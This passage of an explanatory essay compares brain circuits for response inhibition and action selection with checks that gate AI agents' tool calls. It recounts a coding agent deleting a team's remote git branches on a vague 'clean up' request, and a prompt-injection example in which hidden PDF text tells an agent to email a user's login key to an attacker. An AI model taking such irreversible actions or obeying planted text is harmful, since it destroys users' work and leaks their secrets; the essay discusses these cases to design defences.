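# Response inhibition and action selection in the brain as models for overseeing AI agents

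## Background: how a brain and an AI agent turn a proposal into an action

Response inhibition is holding back or stopping a movement, as when a driver keeps a foot off the accelerator at a red light. Action selection is how a brain settles on one movement when several are possible. Neuroscientists often study the two together because both depend on circuits that run through the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and the basal ganglia, clusters of nerve cells deep inside it.

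Engineers who build AI agents face a problem that sounds much the same. An agent is a language model working through a program that can run commands, send messages and change databases. Some of the actions it proposes are mistakes and a few are dangerous, so builders add checks to decide whether a proposed action may go ahead before it takes effect. This is called action gating. Whether brain research can inform action gating depends first on how brains and agents each turn a proposal into an action.

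### From a light to a button press

A nerve cell can excite the next cell, making it more likely to fire, or inhibit it, making it less likely to fire. In the movement circuits, the main chemical messenger for excitation is glutamate and the main one for inhibition is GABA (Rocha, Freire and colleagues, *Basal ganglia for beginners*, 2023).

| Part | Main input | What its firing does |
|---|---|---|
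| Striatum, the main entrance to the basal ganglia | Excitation from almost all of the cortex | Inhibits both segments of the pallidum, and the other output nucleus |
| Pallidum, external segment | Inhibition from the striatum | Inhibits the subthalamic nucleus and the output nuclei |
| Subthalamic nucleus (STN) | Excitation from the cortex, inhibition from the external pallidum | Excites the output nuclei |
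| Output nuclei: the pallidum's internal segment and part of the substantia nigra | Inhibition from the striatum, excitation from the STN | Inhibit the thalamus |
| Thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain | Inhibition from the output nuclei, excitation from the cortex | Excites the cortex |
| Motor cortex | Excitation from the thalamus and other cortical areas | Sends commands down the spinal cord to the muscles |

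Suppose a person rests a finger on a button and must press it when a light comes on. The light reaches the cortex by way of the eyes, and activity builds up in the frontal cortex for several movements that would fit the moment, such as pressing with this finger or with another one. No finger moves yet. The output nuclei fire steadily by default and keep the thalamus quiet, which neuroscientists call tonic inhibition. Then cortical cells excite the striatal cells that correspond to the press. Those striatal cells inhibit the output nuclei, the output nuclei fall silent for a moment, and the thalamus is free to excite the motor cortex. From there the signal runs down the spinal cord to the motor neurons, and the finger muscle contracts. For a simple response like this one, healthy young adults take 200 to 230 milliseconds on average, according to Weber, Kemp and Hinder (2026), in *Has stopping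 stopped making sense?*

Inhibition can, counterintuitively, cause movement. Knierim's textbook chapter *Basal Ganglia* explains this by multiplying the signs of the connections along a route, counting each excitatory connection as +1 and each inhibitory one as −1. The connections from the striatum to the output nuclei and from there to the thalamus are each −1, and the connection from the thalamus to the cortex is +1. The product is +1, so firing in the striatal cells at the start of this route excites the cortex. Other routes through the same nuclei contain an odd number of inhibitory connections, and activity in them holds movement back.

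The press begins in the cortex. The basal ganglia, which Knierim calls "side loops," affect whether the command gets through, but they don't supply the details of the movement. LibreTexts' *Basal Ganglia, Action Selection and Reinforcement Learning* points out that those details come from the loop between thalamus and cortex, since a thalamic cell that the output nuclei have released can fire only if the frontal cortex is also driving it. The same textbook describes parallel loops of this kind for eye movements and for several prefrontal areas, where the basal ganglia may release a plan or an update to working memory.

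This account is simplified and in places uncertain. Knierim says that nobody understands the motor function of the basal ganglia in detail. Besides looping back to the cortex, the output nuclei send branches to movement areas in the brainstem, as the review *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* (2023) describes.

### From a request to a deleted branch

A language model produces only text. To act, it needs an ordinary program around it that passes it the user's request, runs the commands in its replies and returns the results, repeating this until the task is finished. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls this program the harness. The model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests for the harness to run a command, send a message or fetch data. Joshi's rule for builders is that the model's reply "is a request, not a decision".

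An incident logged by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows how a request leads to an effect. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in git, a program that programmers use to keep versions of their code. Some branches exist only on the programmer's own machine (local), and others are on a server that the whole team uses (remote).

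The harness passes the request to the model along with a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call to list the remote branches. The harness runs it and sends the list back. The model then writes a pattern that matches the names of the branches it classifies as old, and replies with a second tool call to delete every branch on the server that fits the pattern. No branch has been deleted yet. The deletion is only a line of text in the harness, and it can still be stopped at four points.

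The agent's proposal is first checked against permission rules, which are fixed lists of what may run without further questions and what may not. Listing branches changes nothing, so a sensible rule allows it. A deletion should not match any such rule, but users also write their own rules for convenience. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands, and that many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

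If no rule settles a tool call, it can go to an action classifier, a second model that reads the proposed call and allows or blocks it. Anthropic now makes such a classifier the default check on most of its plans. The company gives three reasons to block this deletion: the request was vague, the action is destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

Human approval works at the same point in the sequence, with the harness showing the command to the user and waiting. In principle this is the best check available, since only the user knows which branches were meant. But Anthropic found that users approve 97% of such prompts. This suggests that many people click without reading, though the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of those commands were probably harmless.

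The sandbox is a different sort of check. It limits what a running command can reach, and the operating system enforces those limits without any assessment of whether the deletion is a good idea. If the sandbox blocks the network, the command runs but can't contact the server, so the remote branches survive. Blocking the network wouldn't protect local branches inside the sandbox.

If the call gets past all of this, the harness runs the command, the server removes the branches, and a colleague with work on one of them may lose it. Anthropic's log records a real deletion of this kind.

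Any check that allows or blocks actions can make two kinds of error. Its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it allows, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. A check that blocks everything has a false-negative rate of zero but is useless, so judging a check requires both rates.

Rules, classifier and human approval are all synchronous gates here. The action waits until the check has finished, so a slow check only delays the user. An asynchronous monitor runs while the action proceeds, and if it is too slow, the branches are lost before it can stop the action.

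### Restraint, cancellation and veto

The everyday word "stopping" covers both restraint and cancellation, which psychologists distinguish by timing. *Left inferior frontal gyrus is critical for response inhibition* (2008), following earlier work by Schachar and colleagues, defines restraint as inhibiting a response before it has started and cancellation as inhibiting it during execution.

Action restraint means withholding an action before it starts, as when a pedestrian sees a red light and stays on the kerb. Researchers usually test it in the laboratory with a go/no-go task, in which participants press a button for one signal and withhold the press for another. The equivalent for an AI agent is a gate that blocks the command to delete a branch before it runs.

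Action cancellation is stopping an action that is already prepared or under way, as when the pedestrian has stepped off the kerb, hears a horn and pulls the foot back. Researchers study it with the stop-signal task, in which, on some trials, a signal to stop follows the signal to go. Weber and colleagues report that when a stop succeeds after the muscle has begun to tense, muscle activity typically falls off about 160 milliseconds after the stop signal. An AI agent's action can also be cancelled partway through. If an agent runs a command that deletes 200 branches one after another, and a monitor kills it after the thirtieth, the other 170 survive.

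To veto an action is to call off one's own intended action with no outside signal to stop. For example, someone types an angry reply, moves the pointer to "Send", and decides not to click. Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, split a decision to act into three parts: what to do, when to do it, and whether to do it at all, which is the part a veto belongs to. Vetoes are awkward to study because the experimenter has no stop signal to time them from and no movement to record. To study one, Filevich and Haggard (2012), in *Grin and bear it!*, made participants' wrists itch with a mild electric stimulus, which participants could end by pulling the hand away. On some trials they were told whether to pull away or bear the itch, and on others they chose. The brain's electrical response to the itch was larger when participants had chosen to bear it than when they had been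 told to. In an agent, a veto would be the model writing out the delete command in its reasoning, dropping it before making any tool call, and asking the user which branches they meant.

Neuroscientists use "veto" for a refusal that comes from within the system that proposed the action. A classifier that blocks a tool call is separate from the model that proposed it, so it does not "veto" the call in this sense, though it does in the everyday sense. This difference is important when asking whether a system can check itself.

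Blocking a tool call at a synchronous gate is better described as restraint than as cancellation, even though the model has finished writing the call and the action is in that sense already "prepared". In the stop-signal task, the press keeps advancing while the stop process tries to catch up with it. A call held at a synchronous gate doesn't advance, so the gate has nothing to catch up with. An asynchronous monitor is in a position more like that of the person in the stop-signal task, because the call proceeds while the monitor checks it.

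Restraint and cancellation may be less distinct in the brain than their definitions suggest. Weber and colleagues cite statistical analyses in which performance on tasks that test them loads on a single factor, and imaging work in which the tasks engage overlapping but distinct areas. *A supramodal role of the basal ganglia in memory and motor inhibition* (2018), which pooled many imaging studies, found no overlap between the two tasks within the basal ganglia, though its threshold may have excluded weaker activity. There is also a proposal that go/no-go tasks involve cancellation only when no-go trials are rare and the pace is fast. The distinction reliably describes when the stop comes, but the evidence does not yet establish that restraint and cancellation are separate mechanisms.

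### Testing a borrowed lesson

In both the brain and an AI agent, one part proposes actions and another lets them through or holds them back. This similarity alone justifies very few conclusions, for reasons that philosophers and psychologists have worked out.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, set out analogies in a table with one column for the familiar system and one for the system under study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates her method with Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets. Earth and Mars both orbit the sun, turn on their axes and have moons. Earth supports life, so perhaps Mars does too. The rows show similarities between the two systems, while each column shows how the features of one system are related. Hesse required the relations within a column to be causal, meaning that the shared features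 must help produce the feature being inferred. The fact that both planets have moons therefore adds little support to Reid's argument unless moons have something to do with life.

The vocabulary for comparing two systems this way goes back to John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities, the negative analogy is the set of known differences, and the neutral analogy is the set of features of the familiar system that may or may not hold in the other. New lessons can come only from the neutral analogy. A first sorting for brains and agents might look like this.

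| | Brain | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The output nuclei hold movements back until something releases one | The harness runs no tool call until the checks have passed it |
| Positive | The basal ganglia don't supply the content of the movement | The classifier allows or blocks a call that it didn't write |
| Negative | Reward teaches the basal ganglia which movements to release | People write the permission rules and the classifier's criteria |
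| Negative | A button press is over in about a fifth of a second | A tool call can wait minutes for an answer |
| Neutral | The STN can hold back all movement briefly and buy time for a better choice | Would a quick, indiscriminate block help in the same way? |

Hesse's causal requirement has critics. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attracted the fluid. He knew of no causal link between the shared properties and this attraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the requirement is on the right track but too strict for science in general. The strict version seems right for engineering, though. Franklin could test his prediction by putting up a rod, but someone who copies a brain mechanism into a safety check needs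 to know what made it work, because the copy will leave out most of the brain.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner introduced her theory of analogy, structure mapping, in *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983). According to her more recent summary, *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), an analogy holds when the same system of relations connects the parts on both sides, whether or not the parts resemble each other. On this view, a brain and an AI agent can be analogous even though neurons and lines of code look nothing alike. A connected system of matching relations makes a stronger analogy than a handful of separate ones.

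An analogy based on shared structure can also be misleading. The relations "same colour as" and "same length as" obey the same formal rules, but the fact that swans of the same colour flock together is no reason to think that line segments of the same length gather in groups. A more serious example, from the revised Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, concerns microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which scientists have used to argue for life on Mars. Present-day Mars is freezing, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago does. But cold counts against life, so the argument is weaker for present-day Mars than for early Mars.

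Gentner's review describes a study in which Trench and Minervino (2015) asked people to make a persuasive case by drawing on films they had seen. When the situation resembled a film on the surface, 70% of participants recalled and used it, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. Neuroscience and AI safety have a surface resemblance because they share the words "gate", "inhibition" and "veto", so comparisons between them come to mind easily whether or not they are any good.

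Four questions follow from all this. They apply to one proposed lesson at a time.

1. Do both systems face the same problem?
2. Does the brain's solution work for a reason that also holds in the agent?
3. Is the neuroscience itself secure?
4. Is there separate evidence from agents?

The question about the problem guards against comparisons that rest only on shared words. The question about the reason applies Hesse's causal requirement, and it matters most. The philosopher Paul Bartha sets two similar conditions. The familiar system must have a clear connection between the known similarities and the feature to be carried over, and there must be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the other system. The question about the neuroscience is needed because textbook accounts of the brain are often tidier than the findings. If an account turns out to be wrong, the lesson may still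 be good engineering, but it no longer has support from the brain.

If the evidence from agents is strong, an engineer could act on it without considering the brain. The comparison may still have been worth making, because it can help engineers decide what to measure and explain why a result came out as it did. Without such evidence, an analogy that meets the other criteria on the list shows that an idea deserves a trial. Gentner similarly says that analogies in general don't guarantee their inferences, so one has to check them against the facts of the new case.

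The heart makes a good trial run, since everybody agrees that it is a pump. Take the lesson that when the vessels narrow, the pressure must rise to keep the same amount of blood moving. A heart and a mechanical pump both have to push fluid round a circuit, so the problem is the same. The reason is a law of flow. For an ideal fluid in a pipe,

Δp = V̇k,

where Δp is the difference in pressure between the two ends, V̇ is the volume that flows per second, and k is the pipe's resistance. A narrower pipe has a larger k, so the same flow needs more pressure. Blood is not an ideal fluid and arteries stretch, so the formula gives the direction of the change better than its exact size. The physics of pumps is secure, and doctors can measure pressure in living patients. The lesson carries over.

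Someone could also wrongly conclude from the same comparison that, because pumps wear out with use, people should spare their hearts by avoiding exercise. Hearts and pumps both have to keep running for years, and the engineering is as well established as it was for the previous lesson. But a pump wears out because each stroke rubs away material that nothing replaces. Heart muscle is living tissue that maintains itself and grows stronger with regular exertion, so that reason doesn't apply to it, and the evidence from people who exercise contradicts the conclusion.

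## Holding every action back and releasing one

A finger resting on a button stays still partly because the output nuclei of the basal ganglia keep firing. Frost-Nylén, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action*, describe cells there that are active even at rest and inhibit several separate movement centres. Lifting the inhibition from one centre leaves the others inhibited. This basic plan appears throughout the vertebrates.

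In monkeys, a typical output cell of the basal ganglia fires several dozen times a second while the animal sits still. Most cells in the striatum, where signals enter the basal ganglia, are nearly silent. A burst of striatal firing can release a movement only because it interrupts the steady inhibition from the output cells.

In the 1980s, the physiologists Chevalier and Deniau traced the interruption in rats by exciting the striatum with glutamate and recording from cells downstream. The output cells stopped firing, and the cells they had been inhibiting became active. *Cognitive-motor interactions of the basal ganglia in development* cites their work to support the claim that striatal firing releases the thalamus from inhibition. As in the button press, a released thalamic cell still needs the cortex to drive it.

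Other early evidence came from monkeys, whose output cells paused when the animals moved their eyes. Falasconi, Kanodia and Arber (2025) point out in *Dynamic basal ganglia output signals license and suppress forelimb movements* that the textbook account rests largely on that work. That evidence is narrow because an eye moving from side to side can move in far fewer ways than an arm.

### Three routes to the output nuclei

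Knierim's method of multiplying signs gives the effect of each route on the thalamus.

| Pathway | Connections in order | Product | Effect on the thalamus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Striatum inhibits output nuclei, which inhibit thalamus | (−1)(−1) = +1 | Frees it |
| Indirect | Striatum inhibits external pallidum, which inhibits STN, which excites output nuclei, which inhibit thalamus | (−1)(−1)(+1)(−1) = −1 | Holds it down harder |
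| Hyperdirect | Cortex excites STN, which excites output nuclei, which inhibit thalamus | (+1)(+1)(−1) = −1 | Holds it down harder |

The indirect pathway also works by removing inhibition, but it holds actions back. The external pallidum normally inhibits the STN. When striatal cells silence the external pallidum, the STN fires more and drives the output nuclei to inhibit the thalamus more strongly.

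The hyperdirect pathway skips the striatum, so its signal crosses fewer cells and arrives first. It can briefly hold back movement broadly before the slower routes have any effect. There may be an even shorter route. *Motor cortex directly excites the substantia nigra pars reticulata* (Thompson, Wekwejt and colleagues, 2026) reports that cells in the motor cortex of mice connect directly to cells in this nucleus, the output nucleus that most rodent experiments use, and excite them. The motor cortex, which sends out the movement command, can therefore also strengthen the brake on movement in one step.

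*The Basal Ganglia and Involuntary Movements* (Mink, 2003) combines the routes in the centre-surround account. Fibres from the striatum reach a small, specific set of output cells, while fibres from the STN spread widely. When someone presses the button, the striatum silences the few output cells that hold back the press, which are the centre. Meanwhile, the STN raises the firing of the surrounding output cells, which hold back movements that would interfere. How the press came to be favoured is a separate question about competition between actions.

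The role of the indirect pathway is still disputed. In the older model of Albin and DeLong, which *Models of basal ganglia* traces to the poverty of movement in Parkinson's disease, the direct pathway starts wanted actions and the indirect pathway suppresses unwanted ones. Li and Jin, in *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways*, tested this idea on mice that had to press one lever after a two-second wait and another after an eight-second wait. Using light to inhibit the indirect pathway's striatal cells improved the mice's choices, as expected if the pathway only interfered with choosing. But destroying the same type of cell made the choices worse. Li and Jin propose that the indirect pathway contains two smaller circuits with opposite effects on the output nuclei, so its influence depends on how active it is.

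The indirect pathway as a whole can reasonably be described as holding movement back, but that description doesn't fit every cell in it. According to *The External Globus Pallidus is a Basal Ganglia Output Hub*, stimulating striatal cells of the pathway can set off locomotion.

### Removing the brake

If the output nuclei were a simple gate that kept all movement in, damaging them should release a flood of it. Mostly it doesn't.

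Mink's own paper describes much of the evidence against the simple account. Chorea, a disorder of brief, twitch-like movements that pass from one part of the body to another, resembles the release of unwanted movements that the account predicts, and recordings from related conditions show reduced firing in the internal pallidum. But experimental lesions of the internal pallidum do not cause chorea, and monkeys with a damaged STN still have low pallidal firing after their involuntary movements have stopped. Surgeons can also abolish some involuntary movements by destroying part of the internal pallidum, although the account predicts that this would make them worse.

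Mink suggests that the pattern of firing may be the problem. Badly timed bursts and pauses would let fragments of movement through at random, or a partly weakened brake might leave thalamic cells so close to firing that stray inputs set them off. *Diabetic striatopathy*, a clinical review of a disorder that causes such movements, also favours irregular firing with frequent pauses as the explanation, because the surgery works, which would make a faulty brake worse than no brake.

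Turner and Desmurget (2010) take the objection further in *Basal ganglia contributions to motor control*. Many theories of the basal ganglia grew out of diseases that disturb their output signal. The disturbed signal also upsets the areas that receive it, so the symptoms reflect both faults. To separate the two, Turner and Desmurget looked at experiments that recorded from the internal pallidum or switched it off. The results suggested that the basal ganglia help the animal to learn and set the vigour of a movement, such as its speed and size, according to the effort and reward involved. They gave little support to theories in which the basal ganglia select movements or inhibit unwanted ones.

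*The Globus Pallidus Pars Interna in Goal-Oriented and Routine Behaviors* describes an experiment in which two monkeys repeatedly chose one of two targets that were rewarded at different rates. Some pairs of targets were familiar and others were new. Researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that silences nerve cells, into the internal pallidum on both sides of the brain. With familiar pairs, the monkeys still chose as well as before, though more slowly. With new pairs, they could no longer learn which target was better.

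The usual reply is that the output nuclei permit movement but do not drive it. Falasconi and colleagues propose that excitation from the cortex and elsewhere drives the cells that produce a movement, while a pause in the output nuclei lets those cells respond. That would explain why silencing a monkey's pallidum does not release a flood of movement, since there may be little excitation to suppress when the monkey is sitting still.

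The reply is less able to explain the monkeys' good choices. Once an animal starts to reach, several movements are presumably partly excited, and without a gate the wrong ones should occur more often. Perhaps the cortex has already settled familiar choices, or other inhibitory circuits suppress the competing movements. An injection may also leave part of the output intact. Whichever is right, the gate can't be the only thing that keeps a monkey from reaching for the wrong target.

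### Permission for one movement at a time

Recent recordings show that many output cells fire more during some parts of a movement and less during others. Falasconi and colleagues trained mice to reach through a slit, grasp a food pellet, pull it back and handle it. In 17 mice, they recorded 646 output cells that fired more than five times a second at rest. Of these cells, 72% fired less during at least one part of the task, and 88% fired more during at least one part. Of the cells whose firing changed, 60% did both. If the output nuclei simply lifted a general brake, most of the cells should have paused throughout the task.

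The cells changed their firing during specific movements. One cell might pause while the paw went out and fire faster while the mouse handled the food. When a mouse reached twice in quick succession, the pauses came twice. When it gave up a reach before getting to the pellet, some cells that usually paused at the start of the pull-back did not. A single cell thus seems to help release one movement and suppress it during others.

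Recordings alone can't show that the pauses matter, so the researchers also interfered with the cells. Mice learned to press a lever after a visual cue, and on about half the trials a laser made the output cells fire more just after the cue. The mice rarely pressed while the extra firing lasted. In the mice whose cells the researchers were also recording, longer periods of extra firing went with longer delays in pressing. When a mouse pressed anyway, the cells that normally paused for a press still paused.

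This is good evidence that raised output can hold a movement back. The evidence that a pause releases one is weaker, because the researchers could not pause chosen cells and check whether the matching movement followed. In monkeys, too, Yoshida and Hikosaka (2025), in *Contribution of glutamatergic projections to neurons in the nonhuman primate substantia nigra*, found that output cells fired less to allow movements and more to suppress them. They also gave causal evidence that excitatory input to these cells produces the suppression.

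Other recent work fits the gate account badly. *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time* (Ruan and Yin, 2026) reports that overall output rises during skilled reaching in mice. Pausing the output for 12.5 milliseconds was enough to abort a movement, and a burst of the same length made the paw go faster. A simple gate would have the opposite effect in both cases. *Abstract Representation of Movement Parameters in Basal Ganglia Output* (Báez-Cordero, Ortega-Romero and colleagues, 2026) reports that firing in rats followed the position and speed of the movement, and that the same range of firing rates covered a run of several metres or a paw movement of a few centimetres. This seems to fit Turner and Desmurget's vigour account better than the gate account.

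Some of the conflict may come from timing. The Basel laser acted before the press began, whereas Ruan and Yin describe control of a movement already in progress. Falasconi and colleagues also note that some brainstem cells are themselves inhibitory, so stronger output could help a movement by silencing them. A theoretical paper, *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output*, goes further and drops disinhibition as the key idea. It treats the output as a set of weights that shape activity in the target area and must go up as well as down. "Gate" seems a fair term for the output's role at the start of a movement, but something like "steering signal" may be closer once the movement is under way.

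### Refusing by default in software

Computer security's version of holding every action back is default deny, in which a program refuses every request unless a rule explicitly permits it. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle in 1975 as "fail-safe defaults" and based their argument for it on what happens when someone makes a mistake.

Default deny turns a forgotten rule into a nuisance that people notice. If the builder of the agent that deleted branches on a team's server had forgotten to write a rule about remote deletions, default deny would have stopped the command, the user would have complained, and the builder would have added the rule. Under default allow, the command would have run, and the gap might have gone unnoticed until a colleague looked for the deleted work.

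Default deny cannot stop a request that bypasses the check. James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force described the reference monitor, a component that sits between programs and the resources they use. It has to check every request, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to examine thoroughly. Saltzer and Schroeder call the requirement to check every request "complete mediation".

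The output nuclei of the basal ganglia don't meet the standard for a reference monitor, the part of a secure computer system that must allow or deny every access request. They don't sit on every path to the muscles, because the motor cortex has its own route to the spinal cord and brainstem cells receive excitation from several places besides the basal ganglia. Output cells can make a movement more or less likely, or faster or slower, but they don't allow or block it outright.

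### The command gate and its theorem

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, apply the reference monitor to AI agents. They worry most about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. A language model receives its user's request and a stranger's web page as one stream of text, with nothing to prove who wrote which words. Bhattarai and Vu therefore treat the model as untrusted and put a "command gate" between it and its tools.

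The gate works in three steps.

1. Propose. The model picks an action from a fixed list and fills in the details, such as the recipient of an email.
2. Decide. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, checks the proposal against a written policy. It also takes account of the context, including who the user is and how sensitive the data are.
3. Execute. If the answer is "allow", a trusted piece of software turns the proposal into a real tool call.

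In their notation, A is the finite list of actions and σ is the function that makes the decision:

σ(action, details, context) = allow or deny

Deterministic here means that the same inputs always give the same answer. Suppose a PDF contains hidden text telling the agent to email the user's private login key to an attacker, and the model proposes the email. The policy forbids emailing confidential material unless someone has formally declassified it. The key is labelled confidential, so the gate blocks the email without having to recognise the attack.

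According to the theorem, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action outside A, or one for which σ returns "deny", if σ is correctly implemented, contains no language model and checks every action. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these conditions. The theorem is useful because its guarantee depends entirely on conditions that engineers can inspect, rather than on the model's good behaviour, which they can't.

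The guarantee does not rule out harm from actions the policy permits. Bhattarai and Vu say that someone who may send email can still send harmful email. Similarly, if the policy lets the user in the deleted-branches case delete branches on the server, a correct gate allows the command, because the user had the authority and the agent only misjudged what the user wanted. The gate will also enforce a badly written policy as it stands.

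The fixed list of actions also has a drawback. Bhattarai and Vu rule out free-form execution, but much of a coding agent's usefulness comes from a tool that runs any shell command its model writes. Listing "run a shell command" as a single action would satisfy the theorem but provide almost no protection. The builder would have to break the shell into many narrower actions, and would still block some legitimate work. Bhattarai and Vu aim for fewer than 5% false positives on representative tasks and a median delay under 50 milliseconds. These are goals for later tests, so how much legitimate work the list would block is still unknown.

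They also argue that deterministic checks are necessary because an attacker can always find some text that fools a learned filter reading the same stream. That seems right if one wants a guarantee, but learned filters can still be useful. A classifier that checks whether the user meant the remote branches could catch the mistake that the command gate lets through.

### A model that leans towards acting

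The harness may refuse actions by default, but the model inside it can lean towards acting. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model chooses between calling a tool and answering in words. It mainly studies Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. With reasoning off, the first piece of text the model produces shows whether it is starting a tool call.

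They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. Asked to "write" a function, the model called a tool, and asked to "discuss" the same function, it answered in words. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, including what they call the scaffold: the text that gives the model its role, describes the tools and shows the format for calling them. (The scaffold is text that the model reads, so it is not the same thing as the harness.)

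With the full scaffold, the average probability of a tool call was 0.85 when the request was worded neutrally and 0.004 when it used an analysis verb such as "discuss". Gong and colleagues then removed parts of the scaffold. Without the format instructions, the model made almost no calls. With only those instructions, the probability of a call was close to 1 even when the request was just to discuss the code. The tool descriptions made the model sensitive to wording. Empty messages and unrelated questions produced no calls, so the tendency to call tools does depend on having a task.

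To find the decision inside the model, the researchers compared its internal activity h on the two versions of each request and averaged the difference:

μ = average of (h for "write" − h for "discuss")

Adding μ, the tool-call vector, to the model's activity on held-out analysis requests made the model begin every response with a tool call, and subtracting it from the activity on action requests stopped every call. The effect was weaker in longer customer-service tasks with many tools, where subtracting the vector stopped 36.7% of calls and adding it produced calls on 70.0% of the turns that would have been plain text. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

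Gong and colleagues found that "discuss" does more to switch the tool call off than "write" does to switch it on. Analysis verbs activated internal features that pushed against the vector, while action verbs largely left the existing tendency alone. When the researchers disabled the five strongest of these suppressing features, out of more than 650,000, the model began calling tools on 25.5% of analysis requests, even though their wording had not changed.

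The same imbalance appeared in all seven models the researchers tested, though it was slight in one of the newer ones. The largest had 24 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the leading commercial models work this way. The researchers also kept only pairs in which changing the verb flipped the answer, which may make the mechanism look cleaner than it is in ordinary use.

The suppression separates requests to act from requests to talk, but nothing in the study suggests that it also separates safe actions from dangerous ones, which is an important limit for action gating. "Clean up old branches" asks for action, so this kind of restraint would probably not have changed the tendency to call a tool.

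### Whether default deny needs the brain

It's tempting to say that evolution found default deny long before engineers did. But the same anatomy supports the opposite slogan. Grinberg, Schleisman and colleagues (2026), in *From S3Q Theory to Implementation*, a proposed design for machine consciousness, write that "The default state is action" and cite tonic inhibition as support. In their design the system produces motor commands all the time, and a suppression signal g, between 0 and 1, scales each command u down to an output m:

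m = (1 − g)u

At g = 0.9, a tenth of the command still gets through. A circuit in which one part drives action and another inhibits it can be described as defaulting to either action or stillness, depending on whether one looks at the command or at the muscle. Studying the brain therefore can't settle which default a builder should choose.

The reasons behind the two arrangements also differ. Saltzer and Schroeder's security argument for default deny is about forgotten rules and who notices them, and Bhattarai and Vu's is about attackers. Neither draws on neuroscience, so both would be just as strong if the gate account of the basal ganglia turned out to be wrong, as it may well be in its simple form.

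The brain illustrates well why proposing and executing should be separate. *Cognitive Control*, an essay on how the brain gates movements and memories, describes the motor gate as letting us consider actions without doing them. A command gate likewise lets a language model propose actions without executing them, so a bad proposal does no harm until something carries it out. The essay also explains that the brain's gate learns through dopamine, a chemical messenger that carries information about reward. Dopamine makes the gate more likely to release an action that was rewarded before in a similar setting. A builder should be wary of copying this kind of learning, because even if an agent has deleted branches without asking fifty times with good results, those successes do not give it permission for the next deletion.

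The lesion experiments may be more useful to engineers than the gating model they call into question. Physiologists learned what the pallidum does by disabling it and watching what changed. A builder could do the same with a command gate, in a sandbox with dummy data, and count the calls that now go through. Monkeys didn't produce a surge of unwanted actions, but an agent might well do so, given how readily Gong and colleagues' models called tools. If it didn't, something else must have been restraining the agent in those tests, and the builder would want to know what. That result still wouldn't justify removing the gate, because the attacks it is meant to stop may be too rare to appear in a test.

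## Choosing between rival actions, and why that is not vetting

A brain that holds back every movement by default still has to choose which one to release. Several systems may call for different movements at the same moment, and they all use the same muscles. For example, a thirsty rabbit that sees a fox while heading for water can't keep going and run away at the same time. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, call this the selection problem, which arises whenever two or more systems need a limited resource at the same time. They propose that the basal ganglia evolved to solve it.

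In their account, each possible action has a salience, a single measure of how urgent it is. The salience of eating depends partly on the animal's surroundings, such as food in view, and partly on its own state, such as low energy reserves. The action with the highest salience gets control of the muscles.

A good selector also has to give the winning action full control quickly, even when its lead is slight, and keep the losing actions from interfering. Without some persistence, an animal that is about as hungry as it is thirsty could take one bite, become slightly less hungry than thirsty, walk to the water, take one sip and walk back. Redgrave and colleagues call this dithering. A selector can prevent it by giving extra support to the action already under way.

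### The case for a central selector

Rival systems could work without a central selector if each inhibited all the others, since the strongest would then suppress the rest. With n systems, this takes n(n−1) connections. A central selector needs only 2n, one from each system and one back to it. With three systems, both designs need six connections. With twenty, mutual inhibition needs 380 and a central selector needs 40. Adding a twenty-first system requires 40 more connections with mutual inhibition and two more with a central selector.

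Nervous activity uses a lot of energy, so Redgrave and colleagues expect evolution to favor the design that uses less. They also argue that a separate selector and the systems it serves can each change without upsetting the other. Neither argument shows that the basal ganglia are that selector. Redgrave and colleagues think a good deal of selection happens elsewhere in the brain, much of it through mutual inhibition.

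More direct evidence comes from rats. When researchers silenced output cells of the basal ganglia with muscimol, the drug used in the monkey experiments, the rats seemed unable to resist turning towards anything that touched their whiskers and biting it if they could. They didn't get used to repeated touches. Their heads and mouths still moved together normally, so the problem was in which actions the rats made rather than how they made them. This is much closer to a flood of unwanted movement than anything the monkeys with a silenced pallidum showed. The touch may explain the difference, because it strongly prompted movement that the silenced cells would normally have held back.

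Turner and Desmurget, however, reviewed recording and inactivation studies and found little support for selection theories. That the basal ganglia select the brain's actions is therefore still a hypothesis, though a well-developed one.

Only part of the wiring argument applies to software. A link between two programs takes almost no resources, so cutting the number of links from 380 to 40 is no reason to build a central selector for twenty AI agents that edit the same files. The argument about change is better, because with one selector, engineers have one place to inspect and can add another agent without revising the first twenty.

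### How the circuit could pick a winner

Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave (2001) turned the proposal into a working model in *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia*. Each action has its own channel, a set of cells running through the basal ganglia. The wiring is a quantitative version of Mink's centre-surround arrangement. The striatum inhibits a channel's output cells in proportion to that channel's salience, while the STN receives all the saliences and excites every channel's output cells.

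A formula much simpler than the published model gives the idea:

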